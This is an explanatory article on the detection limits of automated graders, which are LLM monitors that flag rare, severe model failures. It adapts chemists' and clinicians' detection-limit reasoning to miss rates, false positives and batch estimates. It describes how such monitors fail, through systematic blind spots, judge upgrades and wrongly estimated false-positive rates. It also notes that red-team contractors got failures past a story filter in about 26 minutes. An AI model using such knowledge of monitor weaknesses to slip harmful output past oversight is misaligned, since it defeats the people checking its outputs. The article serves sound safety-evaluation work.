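# Detection limits of automated graders for rare and severe model failures

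## What is a detection limit, and what would it mean for a grader?

An automated grader is an AI model that reads another AI system's output and flags it if it contains a specified kind of failure, such as working instructions for a weapon or sabotage buried in a piece of code. Developers use graders because people cannot read millions of outputs. A developer can measure how often a model fails by running a grader over a batch of its outputs and using the results to make an estimate. A developer can also use a grader to filter outputs, so that a flagged output is blocked before it reaches anyone or is sent to a human reviewer. Much of the literature calls graders monitors or LLM judges (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots).

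A detection limit is the smallest true amount of a substance that a method will detect with a stated probability, usually 95%. Analytical chemists use it to describe how much lead, for example, a test could have missed in a water sample where it found none. Model failures that are both severe and rare, perhaps one output in a million, pose a similar problem. If a grader reads a million outputs and flags none, the developer still has to work out whether the model never failed or the grader missed a failure. Much of the chemists' reasoning applies to graders, though some of its assumptions do not.

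### What a grader takes in and returns

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The grader receives a task request and either an AI system's response or the full record of the steps it took. In one version of the test the grader returns only a yes-or-no verdict, while in another it must also quote the evidence for any misbehaviour it reports. Evaluators score a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are judgements, usually from human experts, that they treat as the truth. For cases of specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how a task is scored, Yang and colleagues kept a label only if two experts agreed on it.

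Suppose a grader reads 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures.

| | Failure | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual error rates come from this table.

| Quantity | Definition | Here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, π | share of all outputs that are failures | 100/10,000 = 1% | base rate, prevalence |
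| Sensitivity, s | share of failures that the grader flags | 90/100 = 90% | recall, true positive rate |
| Miss rate, m | share of failures that the grader passes, 1 − s | 10/100 = 10% | false negative rate |
| False positive rate, f | share of benign outputs that the grader flags | 198/9,900 = 2% | false alarm rate, 1 − specificity |
| Precision | share of flagged outputs that are failures | 90/288 = 31% | positive predictive value |

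The grader flagged 2.88% of the outputs, nearly three times the true failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats this gap as a general problem, because the raw share of outputs that an imperfect judge puts in a class is a biased estimate of the true share. The paper notes that evaluators commonly report the raw share without correcting it.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate each come from a single column of the table, so evaluators can measure them on a test set with any proportion of failures. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on the failure rate. In a medical example from *Biostatistics*, investigators gave a blood glucose test to 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people. The test was positive in 56 of the patients (s = 80%) and 49 of the healthy people (f = 9.6%). But the investigators had chosen the numbers 70 and 510,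 so the 56 true positives among 105 positive results can't be used to estimate precision in a clinic. AutoMonitor-Bench also has a fixed proportion of failures, because it pairs each of 1,505 misbehaviours with a benign response. The grader in the example above would have a precision of 98% on an evenly split set like this, compared with 31% at a failure rate of 1%.

### Currie's scheme

Chemists once disagreed about what a detection limit was. In 1968 Lloyd Currie, of the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST), calculated the detection limit for one radioactivity measurement under eight definitions from the literature. The answers spanned a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, NIST's retrospective on his paper of the same name. Currie replaced these rules of thumb with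 a statistical test.

The analyst starts with a blank, a sample known to contain none of the substance. The instrument still gives a reading, because of background radiation or contaminated reagents, and repeated readings vary with standard deviation σ. The analyst subtracts the average blank reading from every later reading to get the net signal.

The critical value is the net signal above which the analyst declares the substance present. It depends on the false alarm rate the analyst will tolerate, which is 5% by convention. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the critical value is 1.64σ, because 5% of blanks give a net signal above that level.

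If a sample's true content is exactly at the critical value, random scatter puts half of its readings below that value, so the laboratory would miss half of such samples. To cut that risk to 5% as well, the true content has to be another 1.645σ higher, at 3.29σ, which is the detection limit. The critical value is used to judge a reading already taken, while the detection limit describes what the method can detect and helps in planning. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities*, notes that an earlier convention used 3σ for both, which holds false alarms to about 0.15% but misses half of the samples at the supposed limit.

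The quantification limit is higher still, at 10σ, where the standard deviation of the result is 10% of the amount itself. Between 3.29σ and 10σ, a laboratory can usually tell that something is there but cannot measure it well.

These multipliers apply when the analyst has measured enough blanks to make their average practically exact. If the laboratory runs just one blank beside each sample (paired observations), subtracting that blank adds its noise to the result, and every limit grows by a factor of √2.

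| | Critical value | Detection limit | Quantification limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known blank | 1.64σ | 3.29σ | 10σ |
| Paired observations | 2.33σ | 4.65σ | 14.1σ |

EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), a chapter of a US manual for radiochemistry laboratories, works through an example. A counter records 108 counts from a blank in 6,000 seconds, and the analyst will count the sample for 3,000 seconds, so the expected background is 54 counts. The uncertainty of the difference between the sample count and the expected background is 9 counts. The critical value is therefore 14.8 counts above background, and the detection limit is 32.3. The detection limit is slightly more than 3.29 × 9 because radioactive counts scatter more widely as their average rises.

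The most useful case for graders is the one with no background. If a blank never produces a count, the critical value is zero and a single count is enough to declare detection. The only remaining error is to miss the substance because a sample containing it happens to produce no count. When the expected number of counts is μ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which equals 5% at μ = −ln 0.05, or 3.00 counts. (Currie's 1968 approximation gave 2.71, and he published the exact figure in 1972.) A grader comes close to this case when a reliable reviewer checks every flag and discards the false ones. A batch then has to be large enough for the developer to expect three confirmed flags.

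*Limits of Detection and Quantification in Analytical Chemistry* (Rook and Ashley, 2019) reports that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) both adopted Currie's method. The method is still used in ISO's *Capability of detection* (2025), which covers critical values and minimum detectable values for count data.

### The clinical laboratory's version

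Hospital laboratories follow a close relative of this scheme, the guideline EP17 of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. Pierson-Perry, Vaks and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*, wrote its current edition, which the US Food and Drug Administration recognises for regulatory purposes. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give the main formulas, where SD stands for standard deviation:

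- Limit of blank = mean of the blanks + 1.645 × SD of the blanks
- Limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of a low-concentration sample

The limit of blank corresponds to Currie's critical value. The important change is that the second line requires real samples containing a small, known amount. Many laboratories used to measure about 20 blanks, add two or three standard deviations to the mean, and report the result as a detection limit. Armbruster and Pry quote an older criticism of that shortcut: "It defines only the ability to measure nothing." Under EP17, a manufacturer measures about 60 blanks and 60 low-concentration samples, using at least two instruments and two batches of reagent, and confirms that no more than 5% of samples at the claimed limit fall below the limit of blank.

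The formulas assume bell-shaped noise, but the guideline also has a version that does not. *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* applied that version to 60 blanks by sorting the readings and taking the midpoint between the 57th and 58th as the limit of blank. A developer could set a grader's threshold the same way, by scoring a large set of benign outputs and choosing the score that only 5%, or only 0.1%, of them exceed. This would set the false positive rate, but like a laboratory that measured only blanks, a developer who tested only benign outputs would have no information about misses.

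### One output or a batch of outputs

For a grader, "detection limit" can mean either of two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The single-output limit is how overt a failure must be for the grader to flag it 95% of the time. It is modelled on the detection limit of laboratory tests that give a yes-or-no result. Uhlig and Gowik (2018) plot the probability of detecting a microbe against the level of contamination and find the level at which that probability reaches 50% or 95%. *Multicenter performance evaluation of the Simplexa C. auris Direct assay* describes the procedure for a test that detects a drug-resistant fungus. Technicians diluted a fungal stock in seven steps and tested six replicates of each dilution to find a provisional limit. They then tested 60 replicates at the lowest concentration at which every replicate had been positive, and defined the final limit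 as the lowest concentration detected at least 95% of the time. The equivalent for a grader would be a series of versions of one failure, from blatant to barely recognisable, each graded many times.

The batch limit is the lowest failure rate that a developer can tell from zero after grading a given number of outputs. The whole batch corresponds to the sample, and the failure rate corresponds to the concentration. The expected share of flagged outputs is f + (s − f)π, which in the example above is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 0.0288. Currie's calibration line has the same form, with the reading equal to the blank plus a slope times the amount. So the false positive rate f is the grader's blank, and s − f is its slope. (Chemists call that slope the "sensitivity". Currie warns that in medical diagnostics the word means the share of affected people who test positive, which is the meaning of s.) The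 noise is the chance variation in the number of false flags, and the batch limit falls as the developer grades more outputs.

Grading more outputs does not improve the single-output limit. The two limits can also differ widely for the same grader. A grader that flags half of all failures and no benign outputs is a poor filter, but it can still measure a failure rate. The rate only has to be twice as high as with a grader that catches every failure to produce the same three expected flags. A grader that never misses a blatant failure but flags 1% of benign outputs could be an acceptable filter. However, its raw flag count is useless for measuring a failure that occurs once in a million outputs, because there would be about 10,000 false flags for each real one.

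Sensitivity connects the two limits. It is the grader's average chance of detecting a failure across the case mix, meaning how a set of failures varies in kind, severity and subtlety. Suppose a grader catches 99% of overt failures and 40% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 87% on a set that is four-fifths overt, but 52% on one that is four-fifths subtle. Sensitivity depends on the case mix in diagnostic testing too. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* points out that a test with a higher detection limit finds a smaller proportion of true cases. Yet *Lateral Flow Assays for Pathogen Detection* cautions that a better detection limit need not raise sensitivity in patients, partly because laboratories may establish the limit in a clean buffer, while blood and nasal swabs contain substances that interfere. Grader evaluations that use short, tidy test transcripts may well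 have the same problem.

### Where the analogy is weak

The technicians working with the fungus knew that each dilution held less of the same organism, but no single scale orders all model failures. A harmful output can be explicit but minor, or catastrophic but innocently worded. A detection limit measured on one ordered series of examples therefore applies to that series, and extending it to other kinds of failure is a guess.

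The grader's score may not behave like an instrument reading either. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), an LLM judge asked for a score from 0 to 100 returned 100 on 640 of 660 runs and 0 on the other 20. When the investigators scored the judge without relying on its written answer, it gave successful runs a slightly higher average probability of failure (0.955) than failed ones (0.937). Part of the problem was that success depended on the final state of a database, which the transcript did not always show. This was one judge with one prompt, and other methods do better. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared three ways of getting a confidence score in automated assessment: repeating the question, asking the model how sure it is, and reading the probability it assigns to "yes" or "no". The model's stated confidence was the best calibrated,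 meaning it came closest to matching how often the model was right. It is unclear whether this holds for rare and severe failures.

Benign outputs are also poor blanks because they are not interchangeable, unlike 60 portions that a chemist draws from one flask. A grader that checks for poisoning instructions is more likely to wrongly flag a detective novel than a soup recipe. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) measured this unevenness in a judge that checked whether written answers contained certain elements. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A blank set that happened to omit those five lines would have made the judge look considerably better than it was.

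When failures are rare, even a small false positive rate can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. With a true rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, a false positive rate of 0.1% puts the measured rate about 90% above the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives every item its own sensitivity and false positive rate, and warns that error rates from a convenient validation set can differ from those on the content people see. Currie similarly thought the most serious pitfall for chemists was paying too little attention to the size and variability of the blank.

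The most damaging weakness for severe failures seems to be that grader errors can be systematic. Currie's multipliers describe random scatter, which averages out. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found that averaging repeated calls to a judge made its scores more stable but no more accurate, and that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Graders can also miss faults systematically. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's built-in grader, which the study lists separately from its LLM judges, caught 91% of the faults overall but passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. If each miss were independent and had a 9% chance, 38 in a row would essentially never happen. No number of these cases would have produced a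 flag, so the grader has no detection limit for that kind of fault.

No correction after the fact can repair this. The standard correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, subtracts f from the flagged share and divides by s − f. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tried it on a judge that screened the conversations of commercial AI agents, but the judge had flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so there was nothing to correct. As an illustration, the study also calculated that a reported defect rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of between 29% and 56%. That range gives only the order of magnitude, because the study had to use a sensitivity of about 20% that was measured on kinds of defect instead of single turns of conversation.

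Chemistry has some tools for systematic error. EPA's chapter describes a stricter calculation that puts an upper bound on the error in the blank and adds twice that bound to the detection limit. For a grader, if f is 0.1% and could be off by a tenth of its value, this would add 200 flags per million outputs to the detection limit, however many outputs the developer grades. Failures that occur once in a million outputs would then be undetectable unless someone reviews the flags.

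The chapter also recommends testing a claimed limit by adding the substance to control samples at exactly that level. If the limit is right, each control has at most a 5% chance of going undetected. In the chapter's example, 3 of 10 controls go undetected. That would happen about 1% of the time if the limit were right, so the analyst concludes that it is too low. A developer can test a grader's claimed limit the same way, by planting failures among ordinary outputs. EPA adds that the controls must resemble real samples, including anything that interferes with the measurement, and such controls are hard to make for a kind of failure that nobody has yet observed.

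## When does a small miss rate decide the outcome?

When a grader blocks every output it flags, the failures that still reach people are the ones it passed. Their expected number is

N·π·m

where N is the number of outputs. At a failure rate of π the model produces N·π failures, and the grader passes a share m of them. A model that produces a billion outputs a year and fails once in ten million will fail 100 times a year. At a miss rate of 5%, 5 of those failures get through. At a miss rate of 0.1% the expected number is 0.1, or about one every ten years.

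A billion outputs a year is a modest figure, since language models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time, would produce one harmful output a day on average. A grader with a 5% miss rate would cut that to one every 20 days.

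If the grader misses each failure independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − e^(−Nπm), where Nπm is the expected number that get through. That chance is 99.3% when the expected number is 5 and 9.5% when it is 0.1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the same kind of probability for a model with no filter. They give each query its own probability of producing the behaviour, multiply the probabilities that each query does not produce it, and subtract the product from 1.

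The assumption of independence matters a good deal. Suppose instead that all 100 failures are of one kind, and there is a 5% chance that the grader cannot recognise that kind at all. The expected number of misses is still 5, but there is a 95% chance that the grader catches all 100 failures and a 5% chance that it misses them all.

Blood services use a formula of the same form to estimate how many infected donations their tests miss. Tests may miss an infection that is only days old, and the time before it becomes detectable is called the window period. *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, a study from Benin, multiplies the yearly rate of new infections among repeat donors by the window period as a fraction of a year. In Korea, *Residual risk of transfusion-transmitted infection* put the remaining risk in 2008/2009 at about 1 in 1.8 million for HIV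 and 1 in 68,000 for hepatitis B. The Korean Red Cross collected about 2.4 million donations a year, so those rates imply 1.3 donations with undetected HIV and 35 with undetected hepatitis B each year. Doubling the assumed window period doubles the estimate. For hepatitis E in England, investigators had no published window period, so they used expert opinion and tried both 7 and 14 days (*Fulminant Transfusion-Associated Hepatitis E Virus Infection Despite Screening, England, 2016–2020*).

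### Measuring and filtering

The same miss rate affects a grader's two uses very differently. Two graders might have sensitivities of 0.99 and 0.90 on the 100 failures from the example above, with a reliable reviewer checking every flag.

| | s = 0.99 | s = 0.90 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flags (measuring) | 99 | 90 | down by 9% |
| Failures released (filtering) | 1 | 10 | up tenfold |

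A developer who estimates yearly failures from the number of confirmed flags will be 1% too low with the first grader and 10% too low with the second. This error hardly matters, because the number of failures would vary by about 10 from year to year by chance alone. A developer who knows the sensitivity can also correct the estimate, as *Catching One in Five* recommends. But correcting the estimate cannot recall the ten failures that the second grader released. The number released is proportional to m and the estimate is proportional to 1 − m, so when m is small, it can grow many times over with little effect on the estimate. A grader can therefore be accurate enough to estimate the number of failures but still miss too many to be used as a filter.

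A grader that misses few failures can still overstate the failure rate if it flags many harmless outputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter to block any continuation of a short story in which the model injured a character. They set the threshold so that a score of about 0.2% was enough to block an output. On 100,033 story snippets with human labels, four versions of the filter each missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injurious ones, a miss rate of about 0.1%. The filters also rejected about a quarter of random snippets, though only 2.4% were injurious, so the share of snippets flagged would have overstated the failure rate about tenfold. These false positives did little harm when the filter was in use, because the model wrote another continuation after each rejection and human raters saw almost no loss of quality.

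Some organisations run separate systems for the two uses. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the graders at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Real-time moderation handles what students and teachers see, while offline graders help analysts decide what to fix. For many of the offline graders, the team runs the same judge several times and flags a failure only if every run finds one. This suits an analyst's queue, since a recurring fault missed today will probably be caught later. The same rule would be risky for a real-time filter, because if each run missed 5% of failures independently, a panel of five would miss 23%. The team's tests on severe failures showed no such loss, although those cases were deliberately unambiguous.

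Comparing measured failure rates is reliable only if the grader's sensitivity stays the same across the comparison. The grader in the earlier example catches 99% of overt failures and 40% of subtle ones. If a new version of a model fails just as often, but the share of its failures that are subtle rises from one-fifth to four-fifths, the measured failure rate drops by about 41%. The grader can change too. Rohlfs and colleagues saw the pass rate for factual accuracy fall from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model.

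### Why accuracy and negative predictive value mislead

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can rank a useless grader above a useful one. In the billion-output example, a grader that flags nothing is 99.99999% accurate, while one that catches 95 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign outputs is only 99.9% accurate.

Negative predictive value is the share of passed outputs that are benign. When failures are rare, it barely distinguishes a grader that catches most of them from one that flags nothing, even though it sounds like what a developer wants to know. It is approximately 1 − πm/(1 − f), where π is the failure rate, m is the miss rate and f is the false positive rate. If one output in 10 million is a failure, the value is 99.99999% for the grader that flags nothing and 99.9999995% for one with a 5% miss rate, and almost any report would round both to 100%.

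This problem is familiar in medicine. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the more likely a negative result is to be correct. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* adds that a test with low sensitivity can still have an acceptable negative predictive value when prevalence is low.

Cooper, Nalbant and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, reviewed screening for a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement and affects roughly one baby in 4,000 to 20,000. The negative predictive value was 100%, to the nearest percentage point, in every study where they could calculate it. One of those studies covered an Australian programme that screened 252,081 babies and missed 2 of the 23 with the disease, a sensitivity of 91%. It missed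 one through a system error and the other because the laboratory never received the sample. If the programme had missed all 23, its negative predictive value would have been 99.99%, which still rounds to 100%.

Negative predictive value is a reasonable measure for judging a single output. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule* recommends predictive values for diagnosis because a patient with a negative result wants to know the chance of being ill anyway. Someone reading a single passed output is in the same position, and 99.99999% is reassuring to them, but the developer is responsible for all billion outputs.

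A balanced test set makes the miss rate easier to see. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for AI in radiology, notes that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use sets in which about half of the cases have the disease. On a set like that, a grader with a 5% miss rate and few false flags would have a negative predictive value (the share of passed outputs that are benign) of about 95%. That figure responds to misses, but it doesn't measure the same share in deployment. Reporting the miss rate itself, together with the number of failures the grader would let through, is simpler.

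### When some failures are worse than others

If failures differ in severity, the developer needs a separate term for each class:

Expected harm = N·Σ(π·m·loss)

Here π and m are the failure rate and miss rate for one class, loss is the average harm from one released failure of that class, and Σ sums over the classes. Suppose a developer tests a grader on 1,000 mild failures and 10 severe ones, and the grader misses 20 mild failures and 3 severe ones. The pooled miss rate is 23 out of 1,010, or 2.3%, but the miss rate for severe failures is 30%.

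Now suppose the deployed model's failures have the same mix, and that one severe failure does as much harm as 1,000 mild ones.

| | Failures a year | Miss rate | Released | Loss each | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Severe | 100 | 30% | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Together | 10,100 | 2.3% | 230 | | 30,200 |

A developer who applied the pooled miss rate to severe failures would expect about 2 severe releases a year instead of 30. Severe failures are 1% of the failures but cause over 99% of the harm. Halving the miss rate for mild failures would prevent 100 releases and 100 units of harm, while cutting the severe miss rate from 30% to 20% would prevent 10 releases and 10,000 units of harm.

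A severity-weighted miss rate can summarize this in a single number, which is the harm from released failures divided by the harm that all the failures would have done with no grader. In the example it is 30,200 out of 110,000, or 27%. The rate depends heavily on the chosen losses, and would be only 4.5% if a severe failure were ten times as bad as a mild one. Published severity scales seldom specify these losses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, used a model to grade harmfulness as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on both the severity of the content and the likelihood of real-world harm. This scale ranks responses, but calculating the weighted rate also requires knowing how many moderate failures equal one high one. Since nobody can say this with much confidence, it seems safer to report each class's miss rate separately. *LLM Harms* (2025) takes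 a similar view of risk in general, and recommends tracking individual incidents as well as population-level rates because some harms are severe but rare and others are mild but widespread.

Researchers in medical imaging call the pooling problem hidden stratification. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives the example of a model that separates benign from abnormal lesions well overall but consistently labels one rare and critical kind of abnormality as benign. Performance can differ by more than 20% between subsets, according to *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) compares ways of finding such subsets. Experts can define and label them in advance, but this misses any subset nobody thought of. They can also look for a recognisable pattern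 in a model's errors, or use an algorithm to group similar cases and check whether the model does unusually badly on any group. All three methods could be applied to a grader's known failures.

Pooling can also err in the other direction, if the failures a grader misses are mostly the milder ones. Ziegler and colleagues found some sign of this when they trained their filter on examples that people had written to fool it, and then paid contractors to fool it again. The new examples seemed less egregious, and tended to imply an injury instead of describing one. But this impression rested on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per filter, and when the researchers attacked the filter themselves, they found injuries that were more direct. A developer should not assume that misses are mild without checking.

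A grader's miss rate on severe failures is hard to measure because severe cases are scarce. If a grader misses 3 of 10 severe cases, the 95% confidence interval for its severe miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At MagicSchool, graders for critical failures had to catch every severe case in their test sets, and they did. But the smallest test set for any of the company's graders had 12 cases, and Rohlfs and colleagues calculate that a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%.

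### A single catastrophic output

For the worst failures, a developer may only want to know whether there is one at all. Jones and colleagues have this situation in mind when they write of risks "where even a single failure can be catastrophic". Suppose a batch contains either exactly one such failure or none, and a reviewer discards any false flags. If the failure is there, the grader misses it with probability m. If it is not there, the grader is certain to find nothing. Bayes' rule then gives

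Odds of one failure after finding nothing = odds before × m

If the odds were even beforehand and the miss rate is 5%, a clean result lowers them to 1 to 20, a probability of 4.8%. With a miss rate of 30%, the probability is still 23%. The formula does not include batch size, so a clean result from a billion outputs is no stronger evidence on this question than one from a thousand.

Multiplying the odds by the miss rate, m, is the best case, because it assumes that the developer knows m. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the miss rate is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the grader always misses this kind of failure. The overall chance of a miss is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.9%, so finding nothing cuts the odds by a factor of about 9 instead of 100.

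The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much a small miss rate can matter. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. After further searches failed, French investigators asked a team of analysts to map where the wreckage was likely to be. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they multiplied the probability of each location by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

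For the beacon search, the search analysts assumed that the ships' sensors had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. They didn't go higher because manufacturers' and operators' detection estimates tend to be optimistic. They also allowed for a 20% chance that the crash had destroyed any one beacon. This gave a detection probability of 77%, so they multiplied the probability of every location within range by 0.23. They were more cautious about the first six days of the air search, and assumed a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Even a location that the aircraft had covered perfectly could therefore lose only 30% of its probability before rescaling.

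The analysts still doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. In April 2011 searchers using sonar found the wreckage within a week. The two ships had covered that area thoroughly, but it had a high probability on the second map. Investigators later tested one of the beacons with a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. The true chance of a miss had probably been close to 100%. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) observes that the last search would have failed if its planners had treated the area as already cleared.

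### Does rarity make misses decisive?

Under the formula, a low miss rate matters less the rarer a failure is. The table shows the expected number of released failures per billion outputs.

| Failure rate | Failures | m = 50% | m = 5% | m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

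A grader that misses half of the rarest failures can release fewer of them than an excellent grader releases of the most common ones. The story filter missed about 0.1% of injuries, but injuries were so common that it would have released about 20,000 in a billion outputs.

If a developer can tolerate T released failures a year, the miss rate has to be below T/(N·π). Suppose T is 0.01, or one release a century. A model that fails 100 times a year (N·π = 100) then needs a grader with a miss rate below 0.01%, while a model that fails once a year needs one below 1%. Rarer failures therefore permit a higher miss rate if the tolerance is fixed, but severity lowers the tolerance and with it the permitted miss rate. These effects are easy to confuse because the rare failures that people worry about are usually severe as well.

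A low miss rate is less reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. A person who can keep trying needs 20 attempts on average to get past a grader with a 5% miss rate, and 1,000 at 0.1%, if each attempt is independent. Attackers can also choose failures that the grader handles badly. Contractors working for Ziegler and colleagues, using a tool that suggested word changes, took an average of 26 minutes to get a failure past the final version of a story filter that had missed only 2 of 2,447 ordinary failures.

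Rarity does make misses decisive in another way, by making the miss rate hard to measure. To obtain their 2,447 known failures, the same researchers had at least two people label each of about 100,000 snippets. If only one output in ten million were a failure, finding that many would have required labelling about 24 billion. Similarly, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that direct evaluation cannot precisely measure the failure rate itself when severe behaviour is rare.

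Some methods get around this for the failure rate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, then weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, an automated judge decided which outputs counted as harmful. Any failure it missed would have counted as benign in both the fast estimate and the slower one used to check it, so the close agreement between them is not evidence that the judge's miss rate is low.

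Jones and colleagues forecast risks from much smaller samples. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Suppose a developer knew the failure rate that accurately and put it between one in a million and one in 100 million. If the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the expected number of released failures per billion outputs would be between 0.01 and 50. At a billion outputs a year, that ranges from one a century to about one a week.

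## How low a failure rate can a grader tell from zero?

A developer who grades a million outputs may have no time to check the flags, or no reviewer qualified to check them. The developer then has only a total count of flags, which doesn't separate real failures from false alarms. To find out whether the model fails at all, the developer has to estimate how many false alarms to expect and see whether the count is clearly higher.

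### From flags to a failure rate

Real failures add sπ to the flagged share and false alarms add f(1 − π), which gives the formula from the first section:

Flagged share = sπ + f(1 − π) = f + (s − f)π

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978:

Estimated π = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

For the first section's example, with its flagged share of 2.88%, the estimate is 0.0088/0.88, or 1%, which is the true rate.

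The correction works there because failures produced 90 of the 288 flags, but it works badly when failures are much rarer than false alarms. For example, suppose a grader has f = 0.1% and s = 0.9, and the model fails once in 100,000 outputs. On average, a batch of a million outputs contains 10 failures, and the grader flags 9 of them along with 1,000 benign outputs. The total number of flags has a standard deviation of about 32. The corrected estimate is −56 failures per million for a batch with 950 flags and +67 for one with 1,060. Nearly 40% of batches give a negative estimate.

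*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends setting negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for a single report, since a failure rate can't be negative, but here nearly 4 batches in 10 would show a rate of exactly zero for a model that does fail. It would also bias the estimates upwards, so that their mean over many batches would be about 20 per million, twice the true rate.

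A wrong value of f distorts the estimate even more. If f is really 0.11% and the developer subtracts 0.1%, the extra 100 flags per million outputs look like 111 failures, or 11 times the true number. An error in s matters far less. A developer who uses 0.9 when s is really 0.8 gets an estimate about 11% too low.

### The batch detection limit

Currie's reasoning turns this into a detection limit. If the model never fails, the flagged share of N outputs varies around f with variance f(1 − f)/N. The developer's estimate of f comes from b benign outputs and has its own variance, f(1 − f)/b. The net signal is the flagged share minus the estimate of f, so the variances add, and its standard deviation is

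σ = √[f(1 − f)(1/N + 1/b)]

As before, the critical value is 1.645σ and the detection limit is a net signal of 3.29σ. Since a failure rate of π adds (s − f)π to the signal,

Batch detection limit ≈ 3.29·√[f(1 − f)(1/N + 1/b)]/(s − f)

This is approximate partly because real failures add a little scatter of their own, which is negligible when they are rare.

Suppose first that the developer runs the same grader on a million outputs and knows f exactly, so the 1/b term disappears. The developer expects 1,000 false flags, with a standard deviation of 32. The critical value is 52 extra flags and the detection limit is 104. It takes about 116 failures to produce 104 extra flags, which is a failure rate of 1 in 8,600.

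If the developer measured f on 10,000 benign outputs, the grader would flag about 10 of them, give or take 3. From that, the developer would expect 1,000 false flags in a million outputs, give or take 316. This uncertainty is ten times as large as before, and it raises the detection limit to 1 in 860.

| Outputs graded, N | f known exactly | f from b = 1 million | f from b = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
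| 100,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 820 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 860 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 860 |

In the last column, grading a thousand times as many outputs makes almost no difference. As N grows, the 1/N term approaches zero but 1/b does not change, so the limit cannot fall below 3.29·√[f(1 − f)/b]/(s − f), which is about 1 in 865 here. By grading more outputs, the developer can measure the flagged share more precisely, but still subtracts the same rough estimate of f.

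Only a larger set of benign outputs lowers this floor. To detect a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 134 million benign outputs, even with unlimited graded outputs. Someone would have to confirm that they are benign without using the grader. The developer cannot use unchecked outputs from the same model, because any failures among them would raise the estimate of f and cancel the signal.

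A developer can also use an older model's outputs as the blank, which requires no human labels. With a million outputs from each model, the developer could detect a difference of about 1 in 6,100 between their failure rates. But the comparison cannot reveal failures that both models share. The developer must also assume that the grader has the same f for both models, which may be false if they write differently. A change in f from 0.10% to 0.11% would look like a rise of 1 in 9,000 in the failure rate.

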